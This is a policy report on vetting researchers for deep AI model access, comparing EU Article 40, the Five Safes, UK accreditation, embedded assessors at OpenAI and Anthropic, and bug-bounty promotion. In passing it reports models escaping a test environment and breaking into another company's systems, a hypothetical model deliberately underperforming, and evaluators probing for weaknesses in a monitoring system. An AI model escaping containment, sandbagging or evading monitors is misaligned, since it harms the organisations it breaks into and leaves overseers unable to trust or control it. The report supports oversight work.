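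The developer could narrow this gap by asking the supervisor and the university's signing official to vouch for different things. The supervisor would vouch for the student and for the need, and would lose access if that assurance proved reckless. The official would vouch for the university's security and its power to discipline staff and students, which a central office can judge much better than character.

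The gap is smaller at the evaluation nonprofit. Its director may know everyone who would use the model, and the organisation could lose much of its work if developers stopped trusting it. That risk gives it a strong incentive to choose its staff carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet if one of them leaks something. A duty to report within 24 hours, like NIH's, helps only if somebody notices the breach and is willing to admit it.

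The threat of suspension may worry large partners less than it would worry a small research group. Anthropic picked most of its Glasswing partners because an attack on their software could hurt millions of people. Suspending one for supervising its staff badly would therefore leave important software less well defended, and the partner's managers know this. For such a partner, removing the user or team at fault is a more believable penalty than ending the whole grant.

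None of these incentives works well unless the developer can discover misuse for itself. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos for 30 days to monitor for safety problems. It is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts and answers in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated monitoring still runs, but Anthropic leaves any human review to the customer by default. Until that system is ready, some members of the cyber programme who already had agreements that Anthropic would retain none of their data can keep those agreements when they use Mythos 5.2.

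Companies have good reason to want this privacy, since their prompts may describe unrepaired flaws in their own systems. But this privacy means the first person to read a suspicious exchange may work for the institution that would lose access because of it. A developer could leave the prompts private and still require the monitoring software to send it the number and severity of alerts and the name of the workspace that triggered them. The developer could then ask the institution to explain a serious alert that nobody had reported.

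## The case for approving projects

A developer can judge an alert more easily if it knows what the user is supposed to be doing. A request for a working attack on a server is routine in a study of cyberattacks but alarming in a study of crop genetics. Project approval gives the developer this context because researchers describe their work in advance, while an identity check or a contract with a university does not.

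The main argument for approving projects is that risk depends on what people do with their access. A well-known researcher with a careless plan for storing a model's answers may be more dangerous than a stranger who wants to count how often the public version refuses a question. A description of the work also lets the developer grant only the access the project needs. The three hypothetical applicants want to study cybersecurity tests, so they don't need a model that answers questions about pathogens or the ability to change the model's internals. A developer that trusts a person or a university in general has to guess what they will need.

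Project access also ends when the work does. Suppose a researcher runs one twelve-week study a year for three years. Standing access would last 156 weeks, whereas three project grants would last 36 weeks in total, which cuts the time in which someone could steal or borrow the account by 77%. OpenAI's six-week pilot with embedded assessors also has a fixed end.

Approving projects can also make refusals more useful. A researcher can revise a rejected project if the reviewer explains what was wrong, whereas someone who fails an identity check can do little about it.

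### Approval under Article 40

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, contains the most detailed legal version of project approval. Article 40 gives researchers who study "systemic risks" access to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Systemic risks are harms to society, such as the spread of illegal content or interference in elections. Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which might include records of what individual users saw or the results of a company's tests of new features.

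Every EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the company has its European base decides who gets this data. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers may apply through the coordinator in their own country, but its assessment is only advisory.

A successful applicant becomes a "vetted researcher" only for "a specific research project", under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the delegated act that sets out the detailed procedure. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a vetted researcher who wants to use the same data for a second study must apply again, and a study of three platforms needs three applications.

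Applicants must meet seven conditions. They must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group whose main goal is public-interest research. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and be able to keep the data secure and confidential. The data and the period of access must be necessary and proportionate to the research, and the research must help people understand systemic risks or assess what the company has done about them. Applicants must also commit to publishing their results free of charge.

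Applicants first submit a proposal describing the research, the data they want, the risks of holding it and the measures that would reduce those risks. Each company has to publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also ask for data the catalogue omits. For the invented cybersecurity study, a proposal would name the model version, the safeguards to remove, the test tasks, everyone who would use the model and where they would store its answers.

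The coordinator then considers whether the research needs the data. Applicants who could get the data elsewhere must explain why the other source won't do, perhaps because it is unreliable. A developer applying this test to the cybersecurity study would ask why the team wants raw reasoning traces. The team has a good answer, since a trace may show whether the model declined a task or tried and failed. The team would struggle to justify a request to fine-tune the model.

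Next, the coordinator matches the form of access to the sensitivity of the data. It may have the company send files, or it may require a secure processing environment, where each researcher has a separate login and the operator logs who did what. It sets these terms, and the start and end dates for access, in a "reasoned request" to the company. The company may not hinder the research by adding its own rules on storage or standard analysis software.

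A company that objects has 15 days to seek an amendment. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that providing access would seriously weaken its security or expose confidential information. The European Commission says commercial considerations may change how access is given but do not automatically justify a refusal. If the company loses, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator may decline. Mediation can add up to 65 working days: five to ask for it, 20 to begin and 40 to finish.

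Researchers have no equivalent procedure for changing an approved request. If they need more time or want to add a colleague, they must submit a new application.

The delegated act doesn't require the coordinator to read a paper before publication, so the coordinator must judge in advance whether applicants' publication plans would protect personal data. Many secure data services also check results before researchers can take them away, and "safe outputs" is one part of the Five Safes, a widely used framework for confidential data. Studies of AI models would need a similar check, because a paper about a model's hacking skill could include a working attack. The check should cover only dangerous or confidential details, because a developer that could also object to the conclusions could block papers that criticize it.

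At closure, the company cuts off access and has three working days to tell the coordinator. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the coordinator can also end access early if a researcher no longer meets the conditions. Closing an account on an AI model is just as easy, but the team would still hold thousands of answers and reasoning traces. It would have to destroy the dangerous ones and keep enough of the rest for other researchers to check its results.

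### What has happened to applicants

The application portal opened on 28 October 2025, and a team from two Dutch universities applied that day for TikTok data to study how paid political content had spread during Romania's 2024 presidential election. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application in February, after about 80 working days (the standard limit for a decision), and that the team had failed five of the seven conditions.

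One failure was in the paperwork. All the applicants worked at universities, but they had sent proof of this in a language the Irish regulator does not accept. More substantially, the team hadn't sufficiently justified the data and time frames it wanted, or shown that it could meet the security requirements, even though it had followed standards that had worked in its grant applications. Goanta and Iamnitchi now see the process as "an institutional application with a researcher’s face", because preparing an application properly takes a university's lawyers, security officers and data protection staff.

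Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a September keynote in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said that coordinators had not yet approved any applications and that there are several rounds of questions before a coordinator will even consider approval. By then the standard 80-day limit had passed for all 49, although coordinators may extend it. After nearly eleven months, the procedure had been shown to stop incomplete applications, but no researcher had yet received data through it.

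Article 40(12) provides a separate route to data that is already public, such as posts that researchers need in bulk. Researchers do not have to belong to a research organisation to use it, but they must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and show that they need it. They apply directly to the company.

That last feature has caused trouble. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, including €40 million for breaches of Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, report that X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024. X mentioned only three employees who assessed them, all part-time. It often asked for more information on one point, then rejected the application on another. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes similar complaints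 about platforms generally, including unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months.

Article 40 now applies to at least one AI product, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers could therefore ask OpenAI for records of how the service moderates content, for example. But Article 40 concerns data that a company holds, so it probably wouldn't oblige OpenAI to lend anyone a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which is what the three applicants want.

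### When computing power is the scarce good

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot also makes awards to projects, but for a different reason. The US National Science Foundation launched it in January 2024 to give researchers computing power and other resources that their own institutions could not provide. Applicants describe their research and estimate how much computing it needs. The foundation and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects in May 2024.

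Computing time that one project uses is unavailable to others, so reviewers have to compare projects. An allocation also limits each project automatically, because work stops when the hours run out. A team that uses a tenth of a 10,000-hour allocation for something else wastes 1,000 hours that another team could have had.

Limiting a team's computing time protects against most of what the owner of the computers fears, but limiting its prompts does not offer the same protection. A team that diverts a tenth of its 10,000 prompts may do far more harm than one that diverts a tenth of its computing time, because 1,000 prompts with safeguards off could be enough to plan an attack. The NAIRR Pilot is therefore a good precedent for sharing a developer's limited staff time among worthwhile studies, but a poor one for preventing misuse.

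### A model is hard to confine to a purpose

A coordinator can limit an Article 40 project by restricting the data it receives. If a study needs only the date of each post and the number of times users shared it, the company can remove the names, messages and locations. Even a researcher with bad intentions then cannot use the data to find out where someone lives.

Access to a model is hard to limit to one project. A helpful-only model that will write an attack for an approved cybersecurity test will also answer questions about poisons, forged documents or a real company's network, even if the approval forbids them. Unless the developer narrows the access itself, project approval relies mostly on the researcher's promise to stay within the project.

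The developer has several ways to narrow it, all with drawbacks.

| Control | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep classifiers on for unrelated subjects | Questions about biology in a cybersecurity study | Does nothing about misuse within cybersecurity |
| Cap the number of prompts | Copying the model by collecting its answers on a huge scale | Leaves enough prompts for an attack |
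| Let the model act only on test machines | Direct attacks on real systems | A researcher can copy an attack and use it elsewhere |
| Have the developer run a fixed list of tasks | Any question not on the list | Rules out follow-up questions and reveals the whole test |

If the study has 400 tasks and tries each ten times on both the public and the helpful-only versions, it needs 8,000 runs. A developer that set the cap 10% higher to allow for technical failures would leave 800 spare prompts, which is far too few to copy a large model but plenty for a determined attacker.

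Keeping other classifiers on seems the best starting point, because it hinders honest researchers very little. Anthropic already does something like this in its life sciences programme. The fixed list is the only control in the table that confines a model to a purpose. It suits the final round of a well-planned test, when the researchers know exactly what they want to ask.

The project description helps with monitoring even when access is broad. A question about a toxin from a general account could come from a curious student or a novelist. The same question is plainly out of scope for an account approved only to test hacking skill, so the developer can ask for an explanation at once. The description helps much less when misuse resembles the approved work. The cybersecurity study would request hundreds of attacks, and one aimed at a real company might differ from the others only in the address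 of the target.

### Research that changes direction

Strict approval also depends on researchers knowing what they are looking for. Article 40 applicants have to describe data they have never seen, and Weller told the September conference that the companies' catalogues were still superficial. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) also notes that researchers without broad access may not know enough to specify the data they need.

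Suppose the cybersecurity team finds, in its third week, that the model sometimes seems to give deliberately weak answers while appearing to try. This would matter more than anything in the original plan, but investigating it might require different tasks, a colleague with other skills and perhaps access to the model's internals. Under rules like those of Article 40, the team would have to apply again and might wait 80 working days for an answer, when the whole study was due to last 60.

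A developer could instead approve a programme of research. It might give a named group of people a year to study why models score poorly on cybersecurity tests, with agreed storage but no fixed methods. The team could then follow its discovery without asking, as long as it stayed within those limits. The European Commission took a similarly generous view of public data in its decision on X, which Marsh and Seiling quote as accepting "descriptive, inductive, or explorative studies". But the broader the programme, the less the developer knows about what it has approved, so an approval to "study AI safety" for five years would in effect be a decision to trust the team.

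A project keeps more of its benefit when it can be amended quickly. The developer can let researchers change their statistical analysis or swap one harmless task for another without permission, provided they record the change. It can check a new team member in a day or two. It should reserve full review for changes that add danger, such as switching off another safeguard or moving to a more capable model. If a twelve-week study needs four amendments and work stops during each one, the team loses 40 of its 60 working days when each amendment takes ten days, but only eight when each takes two.

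### Showing critics' plans to the developer

In a good proposal, researchers explain what they suspect, how they will test it and what result would prove them right. A developer that reviews the proposal learns all this before the study begins. It could then train the model to pass that particular test, prepare a public rebuttal or find a reason to reject the proposal. Even a well-meaning developer might fix only the flaw described in the proposal and leave similar ones, so the study would make the model look safer than it is. Researchers who expect any of this may propose less risky and less interesting work.

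Article 40 offers some protection. Applicants describe their planned research activities to the coordinator, but the summary sent to the company need only cover the topic, the company concerned and the data requested. The coordinator may include the researchers' names if the company needs them to provide access. It also publishes an overview of each approved request, which lets the public see what researchers are studying but could also alert academic rivals.

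AI developers could copy this separation by giving the full proposal to an outside panel. The panel would judge the questions and methods, while the developer would receive only what it needs to provide access safely, such as the model version, the safeguards to remove, the names of the users and the dates. The delegated act has a useful rule for choosing panel members. Outside experts whom a coordinator may consult must declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the company or the applicants and no interest in the outcome.

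The developer could fairly object that it knows its model best, that it may have to deal with the consequences of a leak, and that a panel might approve an experiment without realising how dangerous it was. The panel could respond by telling the developer what kinds of dangerous output to expect, without revealing the hypothesis or the individual tasks. The developer could then object to a specific risk, and the panel would decide whether the objection was sound.

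This kind of secrecy mostly ends with the first prompt, since the developer normally monitors what users ask. A better safeguard at that stage is to keep the model version unchanged from the time the panel approves the project until the study ends. The developer could still read the questions as they arrived, but it couldn't train that version to answer them differently.

Outside reviewers also need enough staff. The Article 40 coordinators are independent, but they would be far too slow for a twelve-week study. A panel for AI research would have to decide in a week or two, which probably means paying reviewers who know the models well instead of relying on volunteers. Developers are the obvious source of the money, so the panel would need a budget fixed in advance that no developer could cut after an unwelcome approval.

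## The case for requiring more than one

Reviewers can learn from a proposal what applicants intend to do, but little about who they are or how they will look after the material. Even a well-funded, expert panel could approve an excellent plan from someone using a false name, or from honest researchers who then keep the model's answers on a shared laptop. Checking a passport or inspecting a university leaves different gaps. The case for combining checks is that trust in a person, an institution and a project depends on different facts, so a developer should examine each one directly.

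### The Five Safes

Owners of confidential data have long split the decision this way. Statisticians at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed the Five Safes in the early 2000s, while deciding how researchers could use detailed records about people and businesses. The name refers to five parts of an access decision, each with a counterpart in the invented cybersecurity study.

| Part | What a data owner asks | What an AI developer could ask |
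|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | Does the study need a helpful-only model? |
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Who will use the model, and what is their record? |
| Safe settings | Does the workplace prevent unauthorised use? | Where will the answers be stored, and who can open them? |
| Safe data | How much could the data reveal about someone? | Can the classifiers for biology stay on? |
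| Safe outputs | Could the results identify anyone? | Could the paper contain a working attack? |

The table has no separate row for institutions. Their security is listed under settings, and their training and discipline are listed under people. This improves on trusting a university in general, because an outsider can inspect each of these things.

A data owner can also relax one of the five parts by tightening others. Anyone may read a table of national averages because the data in it are harmless, while individual tax records need strict control of almost everything else. Similarly, a developer that runs a fixed list of tasks itself can know little about the researcher who wrote them. If it hands over a helpful-only model for twelve weeks, it needs stricter checks on the people, the setting and the plan to offset the danger.

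### Accreditation in the UK

The UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities share data for research once they have removed the details that identify people. Before work can begin, the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, must accredit the researchers, the project and the organisations that process the data.

Researchers qualify with a degree that included substantial mathematics or statistics, or with at least three years of experience in quantitative research. They also take a course on handling confidential data, pass a test and sign a declaration. Full accreditation lasts five years. Someone with less experience can get provisional accreditation and work under a fully accredited researcher, which would suit the hypothetical doctoral student.

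Accredited researchers must still apply for access to a dataset. Their team must explain what the public would gain from the project, why the team needs the data, how it has dealt with ethical problems and how it will publish the results. An independent panel reviews these applications.

A data processor prepares the data or runs the secure environment where researchers analyse it. The authority examines the processor's security and competence, and the processor's staff check results before researchers take them away.

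The most useful lesson for AI developers is that the processor need not be the researcher's employer. In most access schemes, institutions both vouch for people and keep material secure. The UK system assigns security to a specialist and relies heavily on training, testing and a personal declaration to establish that researchers can be trusted. An AI developer could likewise let researchers from elsewhere work in the evaluation nonprofit's secure facility. The doctoral student's university would then have to vouch for the student but not build its own facility.

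The comparison has limits, because nothing makes a helpful-only model as harmless as data without names. Someone could also memorise the essential step of an attack, and inspecting their files would not reveal it.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

Developers now tie the deepest access they give outsiders to an institution, a few of its staff and a defined task. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to March 2026, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

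In November OpenAI went further and signed agreements with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size and length of one of the pilots. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the work by METR and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

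| Organisation | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind |
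| Goodfire | Analyse models' internals to help monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI also intends to have METR test its monitoring in a second assessment.

The terms Transluce published show how the checks fit together. Transluce is the contracting organisation, but OpenAI must approve each team member beforehand and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. The terms also fix the task. Staff can request more access during the work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

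Approving individuals as well as their employer makes sense because embedded assessors remember what they learned after their access ends. Someone could read OpenAI's internal records for six weeks and then join a rival. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore suggest vetting the people involved and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts. Conflicts of interest can also be personal. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, but an assessor who owned shares in a developer would still have a reason to bias the findings.

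Critics say these limits fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four organisations seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilots did not meet Altman's commitment, and thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

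OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they can use a set process to get a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. By agreement with OpenAI, Transluce intends to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027.

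The critics have the stronger argument, at least about conversations. A narrow scope is most valuable when the danger is misuse, as with a helpful-only model that will write attacks for anyone. With embedded assessors, the developer mainly fears that its secrets will leak. OpenAI has already vetted the organisation and approved the staff, who work on its premises and its devices. Keeping them away from an unapproved engineer adds fairly little protection, and it means the engineer can't tell them where to look. The company under assessment also has an interest in where they look. A narrow grant can limit the findings even after a serious incident. In the summer investigation at OpenAI, the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

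In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later, the organisation announced a pilot with "scoped rules of access", which gave it less than it had said it needed. Accepting the pilot was still reasonable if it leads to broader access, and Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly how the limits affected its work.

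METR's task shows that a defined project can still leave researchers room to direct their own work. OpenAI chose the training run and agreed to the access and resources, but within those limits METR sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more.

### Anthropic's broader arrangement

A month before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic had supplied equipment and a workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

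Anthropic still deals with an organisation and a small group of its staff. It lists expertise and independence among evaluators' requirements, and says they should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating. The arrangement differs from OpenAI's pilots mainly in scope. METR's team is there to assess the risks of Anthropic's models and practices in general, whereas Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

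Anthropic exercises more of its control at the end of the process, through redaction. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

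In Five Safes terms, Anthropic has a loose rule for projects and a strict one for outputs. The public gets a verdict from people who saw a great deal, but has to take much of the reasoning on trust. It therefore has to rely partly on METR's reputation, where it would normally rely on published evidence.

OpenAI limits what both Transluce and Apollo Research can publish. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. These terms are nevertheless less restrictive than those in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, which required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything.

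### Changing the checks with the risk

Few requests need this much scrutiny. A researcher who wants to count how often the public product refuses a question needs no vetting, and asking for a project plan would waste time. Some proposals therefore add checks as the danger rises.

In January 2026, the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published Carter's framework for biological AI tools, which has four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact might be at the lowest level, while one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data would be at the highest. The checks depend on the level and on whether users download the model or use it through an API.

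| Risk level | Who can download the model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. If the user must also show a reason for access, the developer would look more closely at their identity, perhaps through a government identity document or a video call, and at their place in the scientific community. For a specific project, the developer would also examine the plans. It might read the grant documents, look for institutional oversight, or contact someone else at the institution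 who knows about the work.

The unit of trust thus changes from level to level. The first check is a light one on affiliation, the next is a firmer one on the person, and the project matters only at the top level. Providing access through an API lowers the requirement by one level because the API's owner can monitor use and cut people off. A developer that never let anyone download its models would therefore never need to ask for a project plan.

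That conclusion is reasonable for a tool that does one job in biology. It applies less well to a general-purpose model without safeguards, which can help with many kinds of harm and may need to give only one answer to do so. Carter's framework is also based on case studies, interviews and a workshop, so it is informed advice about which checks seem sensible but does not show how many malicious users they would stop.

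*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* starts from the AI system. It rates each system from 1 to 3 on capability, on autonomy, on the consequences of failure in its field, and on its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use and safety)

If a company offers a system for teaching, which would put it in Tier 1, but the system's capability belongs in Tier 2, it goes into Tier 2, because a harmless stated purpose cannot lower the tier. Developers could usefully apply the same principle to people who request access. If a project requires a model that could do serious damage, a modest project description should not get the applicant a lighter check.

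Access narrows from anonymous use in Tier 1 to vetted organisations in Tier 3, where individual users are named mainly so that their activity can be traced. An independent body would set the tiers, unlike in most current schemes.

Taking the highest of four ratings is cautious, but it lets one mistaken rating decide the result. If a system belonged in Tier 1 and each rating had an independent 5% chance of being too high, the chance of placing it too high would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. The proposal also treats outside auditors and testers as a separate class who need structured access in both upper tiers, but it doesn't explain how to vet them, so it is least specific about applicants like the three in the cybersecurity example.

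### How much three checks stop

An example with invented figures shows the appeal of combining checks. Suppose a developer checks the person, the institution and the project, and each check stops 80% of malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones. If the checks work independently and applicants must pass all three, only 0.8% of malicious applicants (0.2³) get through, compared with about 86% of honest ones (0.95³).

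The table applies this to the 10,000 applicants in the earlier screening example, 10 of whom are malicious. It also includes a more forgiving rule that requires applicants to pass any two of the three checks.

| Rule | Malicious applicants who pass | Honest applicants who pass | Malicious people admitted, on average | Honest people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 95% | 2 | About 500 |
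| Pass both of two | 4% | 90% | 0.4 | About 970 |
| Pass all three | 0.8% | 86% | 0.08 | About 1,430 |
| Pass any two of three | 10.4% | 99.3% | 1 | About 70 |

Each added check excludes more honest people for every additional malicious one it stops. The ratio is about 62 to one for the first check, 300 to one for the second and 1,400 to one for the third. A third check is therefore justified only for the most dangerous access.

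The two-out-of-three rule admits half as many malicious people as the single check and refuses about a seventh as many honest ones. It works because an honest applicant rarely fails two checks by accident. A developer could use it when several checks are evidence about the same thing, such as whether someone is a security researcher. It would be a mistake to use it for requirements that cannot replace each other. For example, a good reputation and a strong research plan don't remove the need for a safe place to keep the model's answers.

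All these figures assume that the checks fail independently, but real checks often won't. An attacker could register a web address resembling a university's, use an email account there to support the identity check, forge a letter for the institutional check, and invent a supervisor to confirm the project. If every check relies on the same affiliation, an attacker who passes one will pass the others too. Up to 20% of malicious applicants would then still get through, the same share as with a single check. The developer might still refuse 14% of honest applicants, who fail for unrelated reasons such as an expired passport or a badly written proposal.

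Even a few good forgeries make the calculation wrong. Suppose one malicious applicant in ten has a forgery that gets past all three checks, and each check still stops 80% of malicious applicants overall. The share who pass all three rises from 0.8% to about 10%. The developer would not notice this by testing the checks one at a time, since each would perform as before. To detect it, the developer would have to send a fake applicant through the whole process.

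Drawing on separate evidence helps. The developer can confirm a person's name from a government document, call the university on a number it found itself, and have an expert question the applicant about the project. The questions are especially useful because a forger may know nothing about the subject. Carter's suggestion of contacting a second person at the institution has the same purpose, but it fails if the developer accepts contact details from the applicant.

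No amount of separate evidence solves the problem of genuine insiders, who have real passports and real employers and can write convincing proposals. Each of the three checks might stop far fewer than 80% of them.

### Delay and cost

Extra checks also take time. Suppose an identity check takes two working days, a project review ten, and a first agreement with an institution thirty. Running all three at the same time would take 30 days instead of the 42 needed to do them one after another, which is a long wait for a study that lasts 60. The developer would waste some effort reviewing projects from people who then failed the identity check, but they make up only about 5% of applicants in the invented pool.

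The developer can save more time by keeping the results of its checks on people and institutions. A person's identity and a university's security change slowly, so the same team's next study might need only the ten-day project review. Over four studies, the team would wait 60 days, compared with 120 if the developer repeated every check each time. UK accreditation already works roughly this way, since researchers stay accredited for five years even as their projects change. The EU's Article 40 procedure, by contrast, starts again for every project.

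Project reviews are the developer's main recurring work. Suppose 1,000 researchers at 200 institutions each do one project a year. If an identity check takes half an hour of staff time, a project review 8 hours and an institutional review 40, the first year takes 16,500 hours, about the annual work of ten people. Project reviews account for 8,000 of those hours and recur every year. If only one project in ten involves access dangerous enough to need a review, the recurring work falls to 800 hours.

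Small developers may struggle even with that. Carter warns that checks at the upper risk levels need continuing support, and that high staff turnover makes even simple checks hard to maintain. The framework therefore favours shared platforms that could manage access to many tools. For embedded assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend standard contracts and a coordinator on the developer's staff for each visit, because the work also takes up the time of the people being assessed.

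The burden would fall unevenly on the hypothetical applicants. The evaluation nonprofit already has a secure facility and contracts with two developers, so its new employee might wait only for the identity check and the project review. The doctoral student would have to wait for the university's first agreement, which could take half as long as the study, although the next student in the same lab could start much sooner.

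## Who can move up to deeper access

The next student in that lab would benefit from a record that other people built. The university negotiated the agreement and the first student used the model without incident, so the developer would have some reason to offer the next student deeper access. Promotion requires this kind of evidence about conduct at the previous tier, and whose record the evidence counts toward depends on whether trust attaches to individuals, institutions or projects.

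Suppose the three applicants each use whatever access a scheme allows them for two years without a breach, and then change jobs. The independent researcher joins a small security company, the doctoral student graduates and joins a start-up, and the nonprofit's employee moves to a university. None of the new employers has had restricted access before.

A developer that trusts individuals would credit each of them with two years of good conduct. A developer that trusts institutions would leave the student's good conduct on the old university's record and the employee's on the nonprofit's, much as NIH requires a researcher's new employer to submit a new application. The independent researcher would have no record, because no institution could have signed for their access. Under project approval, the evidence of good conduct stays in the files of closed studies and helps only if somebody shows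 it to the next reviewer.

| Unit of trust | Independent researcher | Student and nonprofit employee | Their replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Keeps two clean years | Keep two clean years | Start with nothing |
| Institution | Never got access | Start again | Inherit two clean years |
| Project | Has closed files, if anyone kept them | Have closed files, if anyone kept them | Start with nothing |

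A portable record is useful only if it can lead to a higher tier. Individuals can apply only for the Blue tier of OpenAI's cyber programme, so the independent researcher could not reach Red even with a good ten-year record. An institution's record can lead to deeper access. Transluce, for example, plans a fuller assessment after its pilot, but an assessor who left Transluce before that assessment would have no claim to take part.

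Project approval could produce a lasting record if the developer wrote a one-page report when each study closes and gave every team member a copy. The report would state who used the model, at which tier, whether anyone went outside the approved scope, and how quickly the team reported its mistakes. Prompt reporting should count in the team's favour, because researchers would learn to hide mistakes if admitting one ended their chance of deeper access.

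### How bug bounties promote people

The security industry has for years promoted individuals based on their track records. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outside researchers who find and report flaws in its software. HackerOne runs both open and private programmes for many companies. HackerOne's *Invitations* lists three conditions for joining a private programme: an established reputation, a Signal score that isn't negative, and no violations of the code of conduct.

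A person's reputation on HackerOne is a running total of points, added or subtracted according to whether each report was valid, with more weight given to serious flaws and large payments. It depends only on that person's own track record. Two other measures, Signal and Impact, reflect the quality of past reports and the seriousness of the findings. HackerOne's older post *Introducing The 90 day Hacker Leaderboard and Revamped Invitations* describes ranking candidates by multiplying their reputation by their Signal and Impact percentiles. Someone with 400 points, a 90th-percentile Signal and a 50th-percentile Impact would score 180, while someone with 1,000 points, a 30th-percentile Signal and the same Impact would score 150. The ranking used only the last 90 days of activity, which gave newcomers a chance against veterans.

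A good score doesn't guarantee an invitation to a private programme. HackerOne sends more invitations when a programme has received too few reports in the past 30 days, and stops when the programme reaches its target. Promotion at an AI developer would also depend partly on demand, because a staff member has to supervise each researcher.

HackerOne adds checks on individuals for its most sensitive programmes. Its *Background checks* sets minimum lifetime scores of 4 for Signal and 15 for Impact, and requires at least $15,000 in bounties. Candidates must also verify their identity and pass a criminal background check.

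In July, GitHub (2026) announced a simpler rule for its invitation-only programme. A researcher qualifies with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low findings. Members earn at least $30,000 for a critical flaw, compared with $10,000 in the public programme, and work more closely with GitHub's engineers. Newcomers whose Signal is too low may submit up to four reports at first, which is enough to qualify with medium findings but not with low ones.

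Few people get far up these ladders. HackerOne had more than a million registered users by 2021 (HackerOne, *The 2021 Hacker Report*, 2021), but the public reports collected from the platform for 2014 to 2021 came from only 14,371 researchers (Wachs, *Making Markets for Information Security*, 2022). Those reports were about a fifth of the total, so the number of active researchers was probably higher. Even so, most registered users had little or no record.

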